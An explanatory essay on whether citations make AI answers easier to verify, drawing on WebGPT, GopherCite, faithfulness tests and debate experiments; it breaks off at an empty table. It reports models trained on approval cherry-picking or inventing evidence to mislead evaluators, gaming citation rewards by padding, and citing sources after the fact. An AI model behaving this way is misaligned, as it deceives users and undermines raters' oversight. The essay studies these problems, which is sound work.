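# Citations in AI answers and whether they make the answers easier to check

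## What a cited answer is and what it means to check one

A cited answer is a reply from an AI system in which markers link individual statements to named sources, as footnotes do. The reply is written by a language model, a program that learns from very large collections of text to produce new text roughly a word at a time. This process does not guarantee that a fluent sentence is true. Developers have responded by connecting models to search engines and having them show their sources. Anthropic's *Web search tool* and its counterparts from Google and OpenAI now attach citations by default. Research has also grown. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on models that cite, attribute or quote evidence, including 28 from 2023 and 96 from 2024.

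Citations are meant to let a person check an answer by looking at its sources instead of researching the question from scratch. That person may be an ordinary reader or a paid rater whose verdicts help train the next model. How much work the sources save depends first on their form.

### One answer in four forms

Anthropic illustrates its search tool with a one-sentence answer about Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The same sentence could reach a reader in any of these forms:

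| Form | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| No source | Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. |
| Bare link | The same sentence, with a link to the Wikipedia article on Shannon |
| Link with a quoted passage | The same sentence and link, plus an extract: "Claude Elwood Shannon (April 30, 1916 – February 24, 2001) was an American mathematician …" |
| Reference list | The same sentence with a small number after it, and a numbered list of sources at the end of the whole answer |

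When an answer cites no source, the checker has to think of a search, decide which results to trust, and read them. Two careful people may find different pages and reach different verdicts. For harder questions, a search engine may not be enough, because judging accuracy without references often takes expertise, as Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) note in *WebGPT*, an early OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser.

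When a citation gives only a link, the checker doesn't have to search for the source but may still have to look through a long article for the relevant line. Google's search tool for its Gemini models returns citations of this kind. Each one links part of the answer to a web address and a title but includes no passage from the source. In Google's own example, the title is only the name of the site.

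A quoted passage can reduce checking to a few seconds, because the checker compares two short pieces of text. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, gave this as their reason for building GopherCite, a DeepMind system that quotes its sources. But Anthropic's tool shows at most 150 characters of the source, and in the Shannon example the extract breaks off in the middle of a list of his professions. It confirms the date but doesn't mention Petoskey. A checker has to notice that half of the sentence is still unconfirmed and go to the article, but could easily see the matching date and move on.

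If an answer has a reference list, the checker must also work out which entry belongs to which statement. Numbers in the text help when they are included. In one sample answer from WebGPT, three of the five numbered references are passages from a single radio station's page, and the text never cites the other two, which link to other pages.

Schreieder and colleagues found citation marks placed directly after claims in 62% of the papers they surveyed. The cited evidence was a whole document in 43% of the papers, a paragraph in 40%, and a single sentence in 12%. A reader can therefore know exactly which claim a citation belongs to and still have to read a lot of text to check it.

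### How a citation gets into an answer

A search-augmented model is a language model that retrieves web pages while answering. The model first writes a search query. A search engine returns results, and software adds their text to the model's input. The model may then search again. Anthropic says one to three searches are typical for a single fact, and ten or more for comparative research. The model then writes its answer, and can draw on both the retrieved text and what it learned in training.

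One way to produce citations is to have the model cite while writing. The model puts a mark in the middle of its sentence, and software turns the mark into something a person can use. OpenAI's *citation formatting* guide tells developers to give every source an identifier and instruct the model to write that identifier between special markers. Anthropic's *Citations* feature, which works on documents the user supplies, first splits them into sentences. The model outputs a compact pointer to one or more of those sentences, and software looks up the pointer and returns the text. Because the software copies the quotation from the document, the model can't misquote it, though it can still point to the wrong sentence.

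The other way is to match sources to finished text. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that does this ("RAG" is retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for answering with retrieved text). A developer submits a finished answer and up to 200 reference texts, and the service returns the passages that back each sentence. The answer can come from a person or an AI model.

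*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets, mostly using one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Two human annotators judged every claim properly backed in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards and in 69% of those with citations written along the way. These figures are weak evidence about today's products because they average simple and elaborate methods together and the model is far weaker than current commercial ones. The larger gains came from giving the model retrieved documents at all.

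### Supported, true and faithful

A cited claim can have three separate properties, and people often assume it has all of them. It is supported if the cited source, read fairly, is enough to establish it. It is true if it describes the world accurately. Its citation is faithful if the model drew on that source to make the claim, rather than finding a matching source afterwards.

Shannon's birthplace illustrates the difference between the first two. The claim that he was born in Petoskey is true, but the extract in the table does not support it. The full article may well do so, so it matters whether "the source" means the passage shown or the whole page. Conversely, if a careless biography site listed his birthplace as Detroit and a model repeated this with a link to the site, the claim would be false even though the source fully supported it.

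*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google, 2021) gives the most careful definition of support. A statement s is "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies a source P with it and an ordinary listener would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". The statement must first make sense in its context. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out and the system replies "25 years old", the source must support the full proposition that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. The whole statement fails if any part of it lacks backing or if the wording misleads. Google Cloud applies the same rule. In its example, a sentence that names Kate Winslet and Brad Pitt as the stars of *Titanic* gets no citation, because only the part about Winslet is right.

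Even so, the line between supported and unsupported claims is not always sharp. The passage that Rashkin and colleagues use for Harrison gives his birth date and the month of the album's release, so the listener has to subtract to get his age. In another of their examples, the source lists the running times of three films and the claim gives the total for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. To confirm it, a listener has to add the figures and already know that these three films make up the trilogy. Because people differ in what they bring to a text, Rashkin and colleagues had five annotators judge each example.

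They deliberately left truth out and treated the quality of the source as something to measure separately. Menick and colleagues, by contrast, told their raters that evidence supports an answer only if it convinces them that the whole answer is true, and that an answer they know is false does not count as supported. Under that instruction, a rater who knows Shannon's biography would mark the Detroit claim unsupported, while one who doesn't would mark it supported. The percentages of "supported" answers reported by two studies can therefore measure slightly different things.

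Faithfulness is harder to see because it concerns how the model produced the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" to a question about the capital of Germany and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The output would be the same whether the model took the answer from the document or produced it from training and then attached a document that agreed. Citations matched to text after it is written are unfaithful by design, since the sources played no part in the writing, but citing while writing doesn't guarantee faithfulness either.

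To test for this, Wallat and colleagues took a few words from a model's cited answer, added them to a different document, and ran the question again. The model, Command R+, cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random and in 57% when it was relevant but not cited in the first answer. They counted only the answers in which the original statement reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, counted every case, and checked how often the model would have cited the document without the added words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the plot summary instead. Citations moved in this way for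 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and for 3% on a set based on web pages. Further training that rewarded correct final answers did not reduce the rate.

The test shows directly that matching words alone can cause a document to be cited. That the first citation was unfaithful is an inference from the fact that the citation moved. An unfaithful link doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether Ledger played the Joker, as long as the page supports the claim. It becomes a problem when people take a link as a sign that the answer came from the source and don't read the page. Wallat and colleagues also worry about law and medicine, where the documents are hard enough that readers may not be able to judge for themselves whether they support the answer, and so rely on the model having used them properly.

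### How judgements of answers become training data

People's judgements of answers also affect later answers, because developers train models on them. Developers usually use preference comparisons, in which a person judges which of two answers to the same question is better. Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 of these. Their raters saw two answers, each with its own references, and could add more detailed notes, but only the overall verdict (better, worse or equally good) was used in training. That verdict combines accuracy with clarity, length, tone and anything else the rater noticed.

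A reward model is a second model that learns to predict such verdicts. Given a question and an answer with its references, it outputs a single number. In the version that Nakano and colleagues used, only the difference between two numbers is meaningful. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Developers can then have a model write, for example, 64 answers and keep the one with the highest score, or they can use reinforcement learning to adjust the model to produce high-scoring answers more often. Both methods reproduce the raters' habits. If raters gave credit for citations they never opened, the reward model would also score answers higher for including them.

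An automated judge is a language model that takes the place of a human rater, either choosing between two answers or grading one. It is cheap and quick, which makes it attractive when there are more answers than people can rate. Grading support is a narrower task, which is to decide whether a given passage establishes a given claim. Google Cloud's service does this in under half a second and returns a score between 0 and 1, with a default cut-off of 0.6 for attaching a citation. A higher cut-off yields fewer but stronger citations. A machine's count of well-cited claims therefore depends partly on the cut-off, and only a comparison with human verdicts can show whether that cut-off was sensible.

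### What "easier to check" can mean

Verifiability is how readily a person can establish whether a claim is supported or true. "Readily" covers at least four things that researchers can measure, and one can change without the others changing.

The first is the time a checker takes to reach a verdict. The second is agreement, meaning how often two people who check the same answer independently reach the same verdict. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high, because two people who approve nearly everything will nearly always agree. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. If two checkers each approve 80% of answers, chance alone gives 68% agreement, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of about 0.69. Saxena and colleagues' annotators reached 0.873, which is high. Even so, two checkers can agree and both be wrong, for example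 when both trust a misleading quotation.

The other two measures need answers that the researchers already know to be right or wrong. The first, errors caught, is the share of wrong answers that the checker rejects; accepting a wrong AI answer is called overreliance. The second is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects.

Sources can help a reader judge more answers correctly overall and still lead them to miss more errors. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong. Without sources, a reader rejects 10 of the wrong answers and 16 of the right ones, and so judges 74 correctly. With sources, the reader becomes more trusting and rejects only 6 of the wrong answers and 4 of the right ones. The reader now judges 82 correctly but accepts 14 wrong answers instead of 10.

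Different kinds of evidence inform different measures. Controlled experiments, in which people judge answers with and without sources, can measure how many errors people catch, how many correct answers they reject and, if they are timed, how long they take. Projects that train models with paid raters tend to produce figures on agreement. Audits, in which annotators compare claims with the cited pages, establish whether the pages support the claims. Citations need that support to make checking easier, but finding it doesn't measure whether they do. Click records show whether readers spend any time on the sources. Preference votes measure approval rather than errors caught, correct answers rejected, time or agreement.

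## The argument that citations make checking easier, and its weak points

The main argument for citations is that it is easier for a rater to judge whether passages support an answer than whether the answer is true. The rater can read the passages and compare them with the answer, without having to judge the truth of claims that may be technical, subjective or vague. Nakano and colleagues made this argument for WebGPT and credit the idea to an earlier proposal from Google.

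*Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021) proposed a system that would write an answer and link its assertions to evidence, as a good Wikipedia article does. Its example is a person who asks about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returned a list of pages that the person then had to read, while a language model of that time returned a fluent answer with no sign of where it came from. The proposal was meant to help people who search for information, and Nakano and colleagues applied the idea to the raters who produce training data.

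### Why support should be easier to judge

Nakano and colleagues expected verdicts on support to be more accurate and more consistent than verdicts on truth. It is hard to write general instructions for finding out whether a claim is true, because a claim about tax law needs a different method from one about cell biology. Raters can judge support the same way in every subject, by finding the cited passage, reading it, and deciding whether it backs the claim. Two raters who do this read the same passages, so they should agree more often. Agreement also saves money, because a reward model that learns from contradictory verdicts needs more of them.

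Ordinary users should benefit too, since anyone who doubts an answer can follow its links. This is hard to dispute for simple facts, such as Claude Shannon's date of birth. The argument is weaker when the source is wrong or one-sided, or when nobody reads it.

### When support and truth come apart

A source's support for a claim is good evidence that the claim is true only if the source is reliable. To measure the gap between support and truth, Menick and colleagues ran GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and had people judge the same answers in two ways. Raters who saw the quoted evidence found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, while raters who saw lists of correct and incorrect answers instead of the evidence found only 22.2% truthful and informative.

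Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. These are trick questions, so such failures are probably less common on everyday questions. But Menick and colleagues point to a cause that also applies beyond trick questions. Hardly anyone publishes a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so GopherCite can find a quote for the false answer but not for the true one. Articles do debunk the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, and GopherCite quoted one and answered that question correctly.

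Citations can also fail to support a true claim when no short passage establishes it. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". To support it with quotations, a system would have to list the occupations of every president.

One response is to count only reliable sources. Nakano and colleagues had raters score the trustworthiness of the references and accept a claim as supported only if a reliable one backed it or if it was common knowledge. But a rater who doesn't know the subject may not know which sources to trust, and references were meant to remove some of that difficulty. Nakano and colleagues say they had to make difficult judgement calls about this and don't expect everyone to agree with them. An approved list of sources doesn't solve the problem either, since, as Menick and colleagues note, even Wikipedia contains errors, and no list would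 cover every claim of interest.

Developers still train models to make claims that their cited sources support. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trains models to write long research reports, an automated judge gives each cited claim 1 point if the cited snippets fully support it, 0.5 if they partly do and 0 if they don't. A claim with no citation gets full marks if the judge thinks it needs none. This part of the reward doesn't measure whether the snippets are accurate. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) combines a citation score with a separate reward for the final outcome. The outcome reward helps when developers already know the right answer, but on those questions they least need citations to judge accuracy.

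### Why a model would cherry-pick

If a model earns more reward when raters find its references convincing, it does best by choosing the most convincing ones, even if they give a distorted picture of the evidence. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure created this incentive and expected the problem to get worse with more capable models.

Cherry-picking is hard for a rater to catch because a cherry-picked citation can pass every check. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites a study whose results several other studies failed to reproduce. The study exists, the quotation is exact, and the quotation supports the claim. To notice the problem, the rater would have to know about the other studies, and finding them is the independent research that citations were supposed to make unnecessary.

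Searching more pages can make it easier for a model to find a citation for a false claim. Suppose, with invented figures, that any given page has a 2% chance of seeming to support a particular false claim. If a model searches 100 independent pages and cites only those that seem to support the claim, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Real pages aren't independent, since they copy from one another, but a wider search still gives the model more to choose from.

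The evidence for cherry-picking in WebGPT is weak. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of it in how the model accepted the assumptions behind questions. They took 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. Affirming questions, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?", seemed to get inaccurate answers more often. But the sample was too small for a firm conclusion, and the wording had no clear effect on whether the model endorsed the belief. The test also didn't measure how the model selected its sources.

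*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the incentive more directly. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on human judgements of the kind used for WebGPT. In the study, a model read a passage of several thousand words, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Human evaluators had the same passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. Training the model on a reward learned from human evaluations barely changed how often it was right, but it raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%. According to the evaluators' feedback, the trained model defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, among other tactics. The model was small and is now old, and it argued from one passage instead of citing web pages. Still, having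 the source did not protect the evaluators from being misled when they had little time to check it.

A cruder tactic is to cite every document retrieved. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, the judge scores whether the cited documents contain all the steps needed to reach the answer, so an agent could raise its score this way. The developers call this "citation hacking" and subtract points for irrelevant citations. This discourages padding, but it wouldn't penalize a relevant but one-sided source.

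### Looking authoritative

Metzler and colleagues considered it an advantage that references make it easier to show how authoritative an answer is. But Nakano and colleagues noted that WebGPT's answers looked more authoritative than those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, partly because of the citations. They worried that this would add to automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too readily.

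The number of errors a reader catches depends on how often the reader checks and how well each check works. Citations may make each check work better but lead readers to check less often. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reader without citations looks into 30% of wrong answers and finds the error in half of those, catching 15% of all errors. With citations, the reader finds the error in 80% of the wrong answers checked but feels reassured and looks into only 15% of them. The reader now catches 12% of all errors, even though each check is easier and more likely to succeed. Experiments are needed to show whether citations change trust this much.

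### Debate as a remedy

Nakano et al. and Menick et al. both suggest using debate to deal with cherry-picking. The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AI systems each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. Each system gains only if the other loses. Applied to citations, one system would look for evidence for a claim and the other for evidence against it. The approach assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

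Irving and colleagues describe the difference between one-sided and two-sided evidence with formulas from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve. Let H stand for a judge who can check an argument but can't find the answer alone. With one system, the judge accepts an answer to question *q* if there is some evidence *x* that passes the check:

∃*x*. H(*q*, *x*)

With an opponent, there must be some evidence *x* that still passes whatever reply *y* the opponent makes:

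∃*x* ∀*y*. H(*q*, *x*, *y*)

A cited answer gives a judge evidence to check, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to look for a rebuttal. That would be enough for a mathematical proof, because a valid proof has no rebuttal. A quotation from a study often does have one, and an opponent who is allowed to reply has a reason to look for it. With more rounds of reply, a simple judge can in theory settle much harder problems, but only if both sides argue perfectly and the judge makes no mistakes.

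In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues had a program identify handwritten digits from six pixels of each image. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Then an honest player and a dishonest one argued for different digits, each choosing three of the pixels. The players could pick pixels that suited them but could not fake one, just as a system that copies quotations word for word can't fake a quotation. The program picked the right digit 88.9% of the time. So competition can make selected evidence more informative than random evidence, at least when a program is judging which digit an image shows.

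In a debate over a cited answer, an opponent could bring up the failed replications or point out that *Fahrenheit 451* is a novel. Debate could also handle some claims that no quotation can support. For example, Menick and colleagues suggest accepting the claim that no US president was an AI researcher if the opponent can't name one who was. They think statistical claims would need something stronger, and disputes on which society has no consensus would need separate research.

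Debate also can't supply evidence that neither side can find. If every available page repeats the same mistake, the opponent has nothing to quote against it. Irving and colleagues worried that a judge who already believes a false statement may not accept any argument against it. Debate was mainly meant for training. Once training is over, the system can give its answer without a debate, so a reader may still see only one side's sources.

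People seem to judge better after a debate than after hearing one side. Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a person hearing that single adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 with help from AI advisers that cited sources. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after).

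The results for single advisers also bear on cherry-picking. In 140 sessions, a person started with the right verdict and the adviser argued for the wrong one, with citations. Only 49.3% of these people still had the right verdict at the end, so having sources to look at did not stop many of them from being talked out of a correct view. Advisers did better when they argued for the right verdict, persuading 74.7% of the people who had started with the wrong one. Every adviser used citations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the citations contributed. It also differs from ordinary use, because real assistants are usually right more than half the time.

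In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and a single adviser did not help. But guessing would have given 50%, so many of them were still wrong after debate. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. These results matter because developers increasingly use AI judges in place of people. In a 2025 comparison described in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate did better than three other methods of oversight, but all four became less successful as the system being overseen grew stronger.

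### How much a citation should change a reader's mind

An example with invented figures shows how much of a citation's value comes from checking it. Of 1,000 answers, 800 are right and 200 are wrong, so a reader who knows nothing else should be 80% confident in any one of them.

| What the reader learns | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 800 | 200 | 80% |
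| The answer carries a citation (95% of right answers, 90% of wrong ones) | 760 | 180 | about 81% |
| A check finds support (80% of right answers, 20% of wrong ones) | 640 | 40 | about 94% |
| A check finds no support | 160 | 160 | 50% |

The last column follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The reader starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the answer is right and multiplies them by how much more common the evidence is among right answers than among wrong ones. The ratio for having a citation is 95/90, or about 1.06, so a citation alone barely changes the odds. The ratio for a successful check is 80/20, or 4, which raises the odds to 16 to 1. A failed check lowers the odds to even.

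An unchecked citation is therefore informative only if wrong answers are harder to cite than right ones. If only 30% of the wrong answers could carry a citation, seeing one would raise a reader's confidence to about 93%. This could happen if software removed citations that failed a test of support, as Google Cloud's service is designed to do. The reader would then be relying on the software's check. A citation is not informative in this way if the system attaches sources to everything. WebGPT wrote an answer only after it had collected at least one reference, so readers could not tell from the presence of references whether the answer was right.

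The value of the check depends heavily on how many wrong answers pass it, which here is 20%. Some pass because the source is wrong or misleading, and others because the reader makes a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* treats these as two separate rates, and its guarantees depend on both. Cherry-picking sources raises the first rate. If a model cherry-picked well enough that 60% of wrong answers passed, a successful check would raise confidence only from 80% to about 84%, and checking would take just as much work.

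### What would count against the argument

If references make verdicts more consistent, raters should agree more often when they judge answers with references than when they judge the same answers without them. WebGPT's raters agreed 73% of the time, but there was no comparison group judging the answers without references, so that figure can't show whether the references increased agreement.

If sources make answers easier to check, people who see them should also reject more wrong answers. Accepting more answers overall would not be enough evidence, because persuasion alone could cause that. Sources that made people equally more likely to accept right and wrong answers would increase their confidence without helping them tell the two apart.

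Claims that a check finds are supported by their citations should be true much more often than claims that fail the check, but an audit of citations alone can't test this.

Raters who read the sources should rate an answer lower when someone replaces its citations with irrelevant ones. If ratings stayed the same, the raters would be responding only to the presence of citations. The argument applies to ordinary users only if they open the sources at least when an answer matters or looks doubtful. If records showed that they almost never do, citations could still help paid raters, but most readers would be in the second row of the table.

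## Two systems trained with paid raters: WebGPT and GopherCite

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) put the argument for citations into practice. Both projects paid people to judge answers that came with quoted sources, then trained models on those judgments. Current assistants are far more capable than either system, but both papers describe in detail what the raters saw and had to decide, so they are a good place to look for evidence that references help raters.

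### How WebGPT gathered its references

Nakano and colleagues gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser. At each step, the model received a summary containing the question, the visible part of the current page and a record of its past actions. It replied with a single command, such as running a Bing search, clicking a link, scrolling down or quoting from the page. If the quoted words matched words on the page, ignoring capitals and spacing, software saved the passage along with the page's title and domain.

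The model browsed until it chose to stop or reached a limit on its actions or on the total length of its quotations. It then received the question and the saved quotations and wrote its answer. A rater could therefore trust that the quoted words had appeared on the page, but the answer could still misuse them. According to Nakano and colleagues, WebGPT's false statements were typically slips in paraphrasing or combining information, not wild inventions.

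WebGPT first learned to browse by imitating about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the same browser to answer questions. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The strongest version of WebGPT then used a reward model, trained on raters' preferences, to pick the best of 64 answers to each question. Raters preferred these answers to those from the model trained only by imitation 68% of the time, so their judgments had a large effect on what the system produced.

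### What WebGPT's raters did

The full procedure for comparing two answers had seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not get an answer.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of each reference that the answer relies on.
4. Mark how well supported each claim is, and how relevant it is to the question.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
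6. Compare the two answers for unsupported claims, irrelevant material, usefulness and coherence.
7. Give an overall verdict on which answer is more useful.

Raters did no research of their own, because Nakano and colleagues thought such research would be difficult and subjective. In their overall verdict, raters were to give most weight to any unsupported information in an answer, then to whether the answer addressed the core question, and less weight to coherence and citation errors. A comparison took about 10 minutes on average, which is slow for this kind of work, and Nakano and colleagues saw no straightforward way to break it into much simpler tasks.

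For most of the project, however, raters had to complete the whole procedure for only a tenth of the comparisons. For the rest, they could read the answers and go straight to the verdict. Towards the end, they also had to rate the answers for unsupported information and coherence. Nakano and colleagues don't report how often raters skipped comparing claims with passages. They also tried training the reward model to predict some of the more detailed ratings, but this did not significantly improve its predictions of the overall verdict.

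The raters were 56 contractors, most with a university degree, and five of them supplied about half of the data. Their agreement rate was 73% with one another and 74% with the researchers, counting a pair as half an agreement when one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. Under that rule, two people who guessed and seldom called a tie would agree about 50% of the time, so 73% is slightly less than halfway from guessing to perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement may be a matter of taste, since raters judged usefulness as well as support.

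### WebGPT against people, with and without citations

Nakano and colleagues first compared WebGPT's answers with answers their human demonstrators had written using the same browser. Both sets of answers had references, and raters followed the usual procedure. They preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. A model that only imitated the demonstrators would not normally beat them, so Nakano and colleagues took this as a sign that training on the raters' judgments had helped.

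The second comparison was with the highest-voted Reddit answer to each question. Reddit answers don't usually have citations, so Nakano and colleagues removed all citations and references from WebGPT's answers to keep raters from recognizing them. They also hired new contractors who had never seen the detailed instructions, because raters following those instructions might penalize unsupported claims more than ordinary users would. The new raters judged which answer was more accurate, easier to follow and more useful overall, and they could use a search engine to check facts. They preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time.

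Removing the citations did not fully hide which answer was WebGPT's, since it still wrote in a different style from Reddit users. Some Reddit answers also contained links that raters were told not to open, which may have counted against those answers. Nakano and colleagues considered the comparison with the demonstrators more meaningful, partly for these reasons and partly because they thought accuracy was difficult to judge without references. Comparing the two ways of rating could have tested that assumption.

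WebGPT's 69% result could not have come from raters rewarding visible citations, because the answers they saw had none. Citations may still have influenced the earlier judgments used to train the model.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. WebGPT did better than GPT-3 on both measures but worse than people. The two figures differ because "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative. With a prompt that encouraged caution, GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions, whereas WebGPT almost always tried to answer. WebGPT sometimes relied on very poor sources, and in one case it answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true. The 75% is slightly too high, because a processing error left about 3% of answers empty and these counted as true.

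### How GopherCite made its quotations exact

GopherCite searched less thoroughly than WebGPT but had stricter rules for quoting. It sent the user's question to Google unchanged and gave text from the results to Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher then wrote a short answer, the title of a page and a quotation from that page.

Menick and colleagues kept the quotations exact with constrained sampling, a method that limits which words a model can produce next. GopherCite wrote its answer without this limit, but once it produced the marker that opens a quotation, software blocked every word that would not continue a passage in the retrieved text. For example, if "The setting takes place in" appeared only once in that text, followed by "Florida", the model could not write "Texas" after copying those words, even if it gave "Texas" a higher probability.

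Without this constraint, the model quoted perfectly only about 75% of the time after its first round of training. The software was still a prototype, so Menick and colleagues also penalized misquotation during reinforcement learning. But even an exact quotation can mislead if what it leaves out changes its meaning. Some of the examples they used to teach the format joined separate fragments of a page with an ellipsis.

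### "Plausible" and "supported"

GopherCite's raters saw two answers to a question, each with a page title and a quotation but no web address. They were told that the answers came from an untrustworthy model, and were instructed to assume Wikipedia is always correct and not to use outside tools. For each answer, they decided whether it was plausible, meaning a reasonable and relevant reply in a conversation, and whether the quotation supported the whole answer. They then chose the answer they preferred. If only one passed both tests, they were supposed to choose that one.

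Menick and colleagues selected most of their raters for agreeing with them. Candidates judged 20 comparisons that the researchers had already judged, and only those who matched the researchers at least 85% of the time could stay. Of the first 100 candidates, 24 passed, and the pool eventually grew to 113. High agreement in this group can't show that quotations make people agree, because candidates who disagreed with the researchers more often had already been removed.

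GopherCite's best answers were both plausible and supported for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of ELI5 questions. These figures come from small filtered sets of 115 and 121 questions, with margins of error of six or seven percentage points. Correct answers with evidence picked by human annotators met the same standard on 83.5% of the factual questions.

GopherCite did better when it could decline to answer. It replied "I don't know" if the reward model's score for its best answer fell below a cut-off. When the cut-off made it decline about a third of the questions, the pass rates rose to 90% and 80%. The reward model evidently gave low scores to many of the answers that raters would reject. Declining helps avoid badly supported answers, but it doesn't help with a false answer that raters would accept.

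On TruthfulQA, 22.2% of GopherCite's answers were both true and informative, hardly better than the 21.2% for Gopher answering without quotations. The share that were true fell from 31.0% to 22.4%, probably in part because GopherCite tried to answer almost every question and so earned little credit for admitting ignorance. Its training rewarded convincing quotations, even when they came from a slogan or a novel.

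The raters' comments suggest they saw that some of these answers were not literally true, yet they still marked them as supported. Strictly, this went against their instructions, but the quotations did match the answers, and Menick and colleagues think the format encouraged raters to read the rules loosely.

WebGPT scored much higher on the same test, at 54%. Nakano and colleagues credit Bing's filtering and their instructions to prefer reliable sources. GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned. But the two systems also had different underlying models and raters with different instructions, so the gap doesn't show how much the choice of sources mattered.

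Menick and colleagues also compared GopherCite's answers with Reddit answers, but unlike the WebGPT comparison, theirs kept the citations. They used only Reddit answers that contained links, gave the citations on both sides the same format, and merged each GopherCite answer with its quotation into one text. Raters preferred GopherCite 42.9% of the time. They often chose by structure rather than content, and one said it was hard to decide when both answers gave much the same information in different words. Choosing by presentation is reasonable in such cases. But the researchers also instructed raters to treat convincing answers as better and not to open the linked pages, which favours an answer that only looks well sourced.

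### Whether the references helped the raters

Both projects argued that references help raters, but neither measured the benefit, since neither had the same raters judge the same answers with and without references. WebGPT's raters saw references when they compared its answers with the demonstrators', and a different set of raters saw no references when they compared its answers with Reddit's. People judged GopherCite's TruthfulQA answers both with and without the evidence, but they were asked different questions about the answers in each case, and those without the evidence could consult a list of answers.

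One part of the GopherCite study comes closer to a test. Menick and colleagues showed raters the correct answers to the short factual questions, with evidence of varying quality.

| Evidence shown with the correct answer | Judged plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| Passage chosen by human annotators | 83.5% |
| Sentence closest in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% |
| First sentence of the Wikipedia article | 19.1% |
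| Random sentence from the article | 3.5% |

The answers were the same in every row, so the raters must have been reading the evidence. They also compared two versions of the same correct answer, and preferred the one backed by the closest-matching sentence to the one backed by the annotators' passage only 34.5% of the time, with ties counted as half. This is good evidence that trained raters don't give credit for just any quotation, at least when the quotation is short and on the same screen, and they are asked about it directly.

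This doesn't show that quotations help raters catch errors, because none of these answers was meant to be wrong. The bottom row also shows a drawback of judging only whether the evidence supports an answer. Raters followed their instructions and rejected nearly all of the correct answers when the evidence was irrelevant. If the goal had been to judge which answers were true, accepting all of them would have been more accurate.

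Nakano and colleagues expected WebGPT to invent fewer facts than GPT-3 but didn't test this directly, because raters found subtle inventions hard to spot. That is discouraging, but the difficulty may have been mainly with GPT-3's answers, which had no references.

### Does training on approval produce misleading evidence?

Wen and colleagues ran three versions of their experiment on whether training on approval makes a model more misleading. In one, the reward model was trained on people's judgements of arguments about reading passages. In another, it was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. The third used programming problems and based the reward on whether a program passed two simple tests.

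| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval of all outputs | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
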